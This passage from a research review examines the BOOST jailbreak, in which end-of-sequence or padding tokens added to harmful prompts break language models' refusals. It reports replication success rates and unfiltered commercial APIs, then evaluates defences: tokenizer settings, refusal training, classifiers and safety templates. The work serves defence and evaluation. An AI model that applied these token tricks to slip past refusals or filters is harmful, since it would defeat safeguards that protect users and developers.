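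Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, tested a method similar to BOOST, but used padding tokens instead of end-of-sequence tokens. A model should normally ignore padding tokens, but programming errors can cause it to process them as real input. They reproduced this deliberately by placing up to 128 padding tokens before the prompt. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, and used a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to judge the replies. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but gave harmful replies to 77.5 per cent of the requests with 128.

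Himelstein and colleagues write that this "seems to coincide" with the BOOST finding. Their result supports the general claim that tokens without content can defeat a refusal, using different requests and a different judge. Each rate also comes from one fixed number of tokens, so it isn't inflated by allowing 19 tries. But the tokens came before the request instead of after it, and the effect needed far more of them than BOOST's maximum of 19. Putting 128 meaningless tokens at the start of a prompt may disrupt a model in ways that adding a few at the end does not.

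The choice of model could explain why this result differs from the one on Gemma-2B, where padding did not help. Himelstein and colleagues found that padding barely changed the Gemma models' internal activity or the quality of their replies, but did far more damage to Llama-2-7B. When asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B gave an empty reply with 8 padding tokens and gibberish with 16 or more. The choice of padding token could also matter. The paper mentions that programmers sometimes reuse eos for padding, but does not specify which token served as padding for Llama-3.1-8B. If that token was eos, the experiment was closer to BOOST than it appears.

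*Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (2024), a competition report, describes an attack whose designers drew on earlier research into eos tokens. They combined special tokens with role-play and a compliant opening, so the attack's success doesn't show how much the eos token contributed.

A direct replication would take little work, since the original models are still available. It would be more useful to test current models, with the number of tokens fixed in advance and other tokens given as many tries as end-of-sequence tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, the newest model for which any of these studies gives a success rate, came out in July 2024.

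## Filtering the tokens and training models to withstand them

Developers can defend against BOOST by filtering end-of-sequence tokens out of users' messages, or by training the model to refuse harmful requests even when the tokens are present. Filtering takes little compute, but it works only if the attacker doesn't run the tokenizer. Training changes the model itself, so the protection remains even when the attacker runs the model, but it can make the model worse at other tasks.

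### Three ways to handle a typed marker

When a user's message contains the typed form of a special token, the service can delete the token, reject the message, or encode the token as ordinary text.

*Tokenization*, a note by the developers of the Chinese model Qwen-7B, gives a harmless example: a line of code that prints the end-of-document marker on the screen. If the tokenizer treats the marker as ordinary text, the line becomes eight tokens: the command "print", punctuation, and fragments of the marker such as "endo", "ft" and "ext". If it treats the marker as a special token, the line becomes four tokens: the command, the punctuation before the marker, the marker itself and the punctuation after it. The model then receives a signal in the middle of the line that the document has ended, instead of a complete line of code that mentions a marker.

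Each choice causes problems for people who write about markers for legitimate reasons. Deletion changes their text without notice. If a programmer asks why a marker breaks their code, the model receives the question without the marker.

When input is rejected, the user learns what went wrong, but a single marker in a long document stops the whole request. OpenAI's tokenizer library rejects such input by default. Developers can change the setting so that the library reads the marker as either a special token or ordinary text, as shown in Gemfury's *tiktoken / core.py*, a copy of the library's code.

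Encoding the marker as ordinary text keeps the whole message and adds only a few tokens. It inconveniences developers, who often write an entire prompt as one string, including the template, and rely on the tokenizer to recognise the markers in it. Qwen's tokenizer originally treated all markers as ordinary text. Its developers reversed this default because it made extra work for programmers and conflicted with common practice, even though they call that practice unsafe. The code change, *refactor tokenization and update readme*, kept the protection in the function that assembles chat messages, so whether the model is protected depends on which function a programmer calls.

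Hugging Face's widely used library has a similar default. According to its reference page, *Tokenizer*, the setting that splits markers into ordinary tokens is off unless a developer turns it on. Willison notes that the setting has existed since August 2023, but developers who have never heard of the problem still get the riskier behaviour.

In a safer design, the service tokenizes each message separately, with special tokens switched off, and then adds the template's special tokens around it by ID number. Nobody has to remember a setting. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes this approach. Mistral's first chat format wrote the tags around a user's instruction as plain text, so users could break the template by typing the same tags. Later versions replaced the tags with tokens that exist only as numbers, which typed text can't produce.

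For most services, encoding markers as ordinary text is the best of the three choices because it preserves the whole message. It should also remove most of BOOST's effect. In the 2024 comparison on Gemma-2B, ordinary tokens lowered the attack success rate, although that test did not include a marker spelled out in ordinary tokens.

Filtering the tokens doesn't restrain someone who runs an open-weight model, because they also control its tokenizer. Even if the developer shipped the model with the safest possible defaults, the user could change them in one line of code. All of BOOST's measured success rates from 2024 come from open-weight models.

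### What the missing filters show

The two versions of the BOOST paper differ on how well commercial services are protected. In 2024, Yu and colleagues listed filtering as a major limitation of the attack, citing Carlini's post as a report that ChatGPT's web interface removed the end-of-text token. They expected BOOST to be less effective against commercial models both because of filtering and because outsiders may not know which eos token a company's model uses. In 2025, Yu and colleagues found that the APIs through which developers' programs send requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen models "do not filter eos tokens, making them similarly vulnerable".

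The two statements can both be true. Carlini used a chat website in mid-2023, while the later finding concerns programming interfaces. A company may clean up text on its website but pass developers' text through unchanged. Carlini's conclusion was also an inference from GPT-4's behavior. The talk *Token Injection* supports the general point that special tokens in ordinary input can still reach models on hosted platforms, including Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

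The claim that the services are "similarly vulnerable" goes further than the finding that they don't filter the tokens. Without a filter, the tokens reach the model, but it may still refuse. The open models in the 2024 tests had no filter either, and some of them still refused almost every request. For the commercial services, the 2025 abstract reports only that the filter is missing. Supporting the comparison would require success rates on those services with and without the tokens.

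A service that encodes eos markers as ordinary text does not remove them, so someone could call it unfiltered even though the model never receives a special token. The abstract's wording implies that the eos tokens themselves got through. If so, the services should block them whatever the attack's success rate turns out to be, because few users have any reason to send a real eos token.

When Carlini told OpenAI about his discovery in July 2023, the company replied that it was not worried about anyone exploiting it. Later that year, other researchers showed that prompts with a repeated token could disrupt ChatGPT's models. OpenAI then began to filter such prompts, but Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* reports that the filter was too narrow.

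### Refusal training that includes the tokens

Removing special tokens is not a complete defence, so a model's own refusals matter even when a filter is in place. In 2024, Yu and colleagues proposed adding eos tokens to safety training examples so that the model learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones when the tokens are present, but they left testing this to future work. The abstract of the 2025 version mentions defences that would make refusal boundaries "more robust and generalizable", but reports no results for them.

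The training would be simple. Developers would take harmful requests from their existing data, add eos tokens to some of them and pair every version with a refusal. They would also have to add the tokens to some harmless requests and pair every version of those with an ordinary answer. Otherwise the tokens would appear only after harmful requests, and the model could learn to refuse any request followed by them.

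Jiang and colleagues ran the closest experiment, on a different weakness. They trained a Vicuna model to withstand attacks that alter its chat template. After the standard training, attacks with one kind of alteration succeeded on 1.3 or 2.6 per cent of requests, depending on the measure of success, but attacks with another kind still succeeded on 35.3 or 33.3 per cent. After 20 passes through the training data, both kinds had a success rate of 0 on both measures.

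However, the longer training made the model less useful. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of a model's conversation out of 10, was 6.15 after the standard training and 6.02 after the longer training. Jiang and colleagues call the drop significant and see it as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

Other work suggests that the trade-off can be mild. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) compares defences against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it was only meant to process, such as a web page. It used a computer search to find strong attacks on Llama-3-8B and tested usefulness separately:

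| Defence | Optimised attacks that succeed (%) | Usefulness score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 26.5 |
| Written reminder in the prompt | 96.6 | 24.4 |
| A few trained tokens at the start | 37.5 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning, three variants | 1.9 to 4.8 | 27.0 to 28.0 |

Fine-tuning stopped nearly all the attacks without lowering the usefulness score, and usefulness on a second benchmark changed by at most 2.5 points. The written reminder did not help. These models learned to ignore instructions in the wrong place, which is a different skill from recognising a harmful request. The result therefore shows only that models can be trained to resist attacks with little loss of usefulness.

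The defence with a few trained tokens is almost the reverse of BOOST, since it uses tokens without words to make a model harder to attack. A computer tunes the tokens, and a service can then add them to the input without retraining the model. They worked far better at the start of the input than at the end, and the paper suggests this is because tokens at the start have more control over the output. They are a much weaker defence than fine-tuning.

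### What a fair test would measure

A test of refusal training against BOOST would need four groups of requests, none of them used in the training:

| Request | Without added tokens | With added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The model should refuse at least as often as before the training | The model should refuse as often as it does without the tokens |
| Harmless | Needless refusals should not increase | Needless refusals should not increase |

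Harmless requests with tokens are the easiest group to leave out, but only they would show whether a model had learned to refuse any request containing the tokens. Requests with and without tokens should also get the same number of tries, unlike in the 2024 tests of bare requests.

The test would need more requests than the 128 in those experiments. Even if none of the 128 succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as

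1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 1,000 requests and no successes, the limit would fall to 0.3 per cent.

Finally, the test should include tokens that the model did not see in training, such as the start-of-text token or the single space that Lin and colleagues added. A model that resists eos but not these tokens has only learned to recognise one attack. The uneven results from Jiang and colleagues' standard training suggest this could easily happen.

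### Classifiers and other layers

Developers can combine filtering and training. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) tested both on Llama-3.1-8B against an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying. The fine-tuning data mixed attacks with ordinary harmless conversations. Fine-tuning and cleaning the input each brought an incremental improvement, which is a reason to use them together.

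A service can also use classifiers separate from the model: an input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the reply before the user sees it. Both are well placed to catch BOOST when it appends tokens to a bare harmful request. If the input classifier receives the text without the added tokens, its input is a plainly harmful request. If it receives the tokens too and is itself a language model, they may also affect it. An output classifier that reads only the reply is not exposed to the tokens.

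The ChatGPT judge in the 2024 experiments gives a rough idea of how well a simple output classifier works. Based on Yu and colleagues' check of its accuracy, it would have let through more than one in five harmful replies and blocked about one in nine safe ones. It was a general-purpose model following a short instruction, and the safe replies came from failed jailbreaks, which are harder to judge than everyday conversation. A classifier built for this task should do considerably better.

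Even an imperfect classifier helps when its mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose a model answers 10 per cent of harmful requests and the classifier misses 20 per cent of the harmful replies. If the two fail independently, only 2 per cent of harmful requests succeed. An attacker with 19 independent tries per request would still succeed about 32 per cent of the time, so a service also needs to detect accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier.

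Some researchers build the check into the model instead. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, add a special token to the model's vocabulary and train the model to produce it to warn of harm. They argue that ordinary refusal training changes the model's replies so drastically that it reduces capability, and that it may leave the model open to attacks that make a compliant first word likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose STShield, which trains a model to add a one-token safety verdict to its reply.

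These methods may help defend against BOOST if the findings of Zhao and colleagues on harmfulness and refusal apply to it. If the model still represents a request as harmful but fails to refuse, that representation could lead it to produce a warning token. But the model produces the warning after the eos tokens, just as it does a refusal, so the eos tokens might suppress both. Testing either method on prompts with added eos tokens would settle this.

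A developer who cannot retrain a model can put safety instructions in the chat template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) found that a safety-oriented template combined with a similar system prompt raised refusals of malicious requests by 12.5 per cent on average. None of the models refused any of the harmless test requests. The paper presents this as protection against untrusted users. Like a filter, the template works only while the developer controls it, and anyone who downloads the model can replace it.
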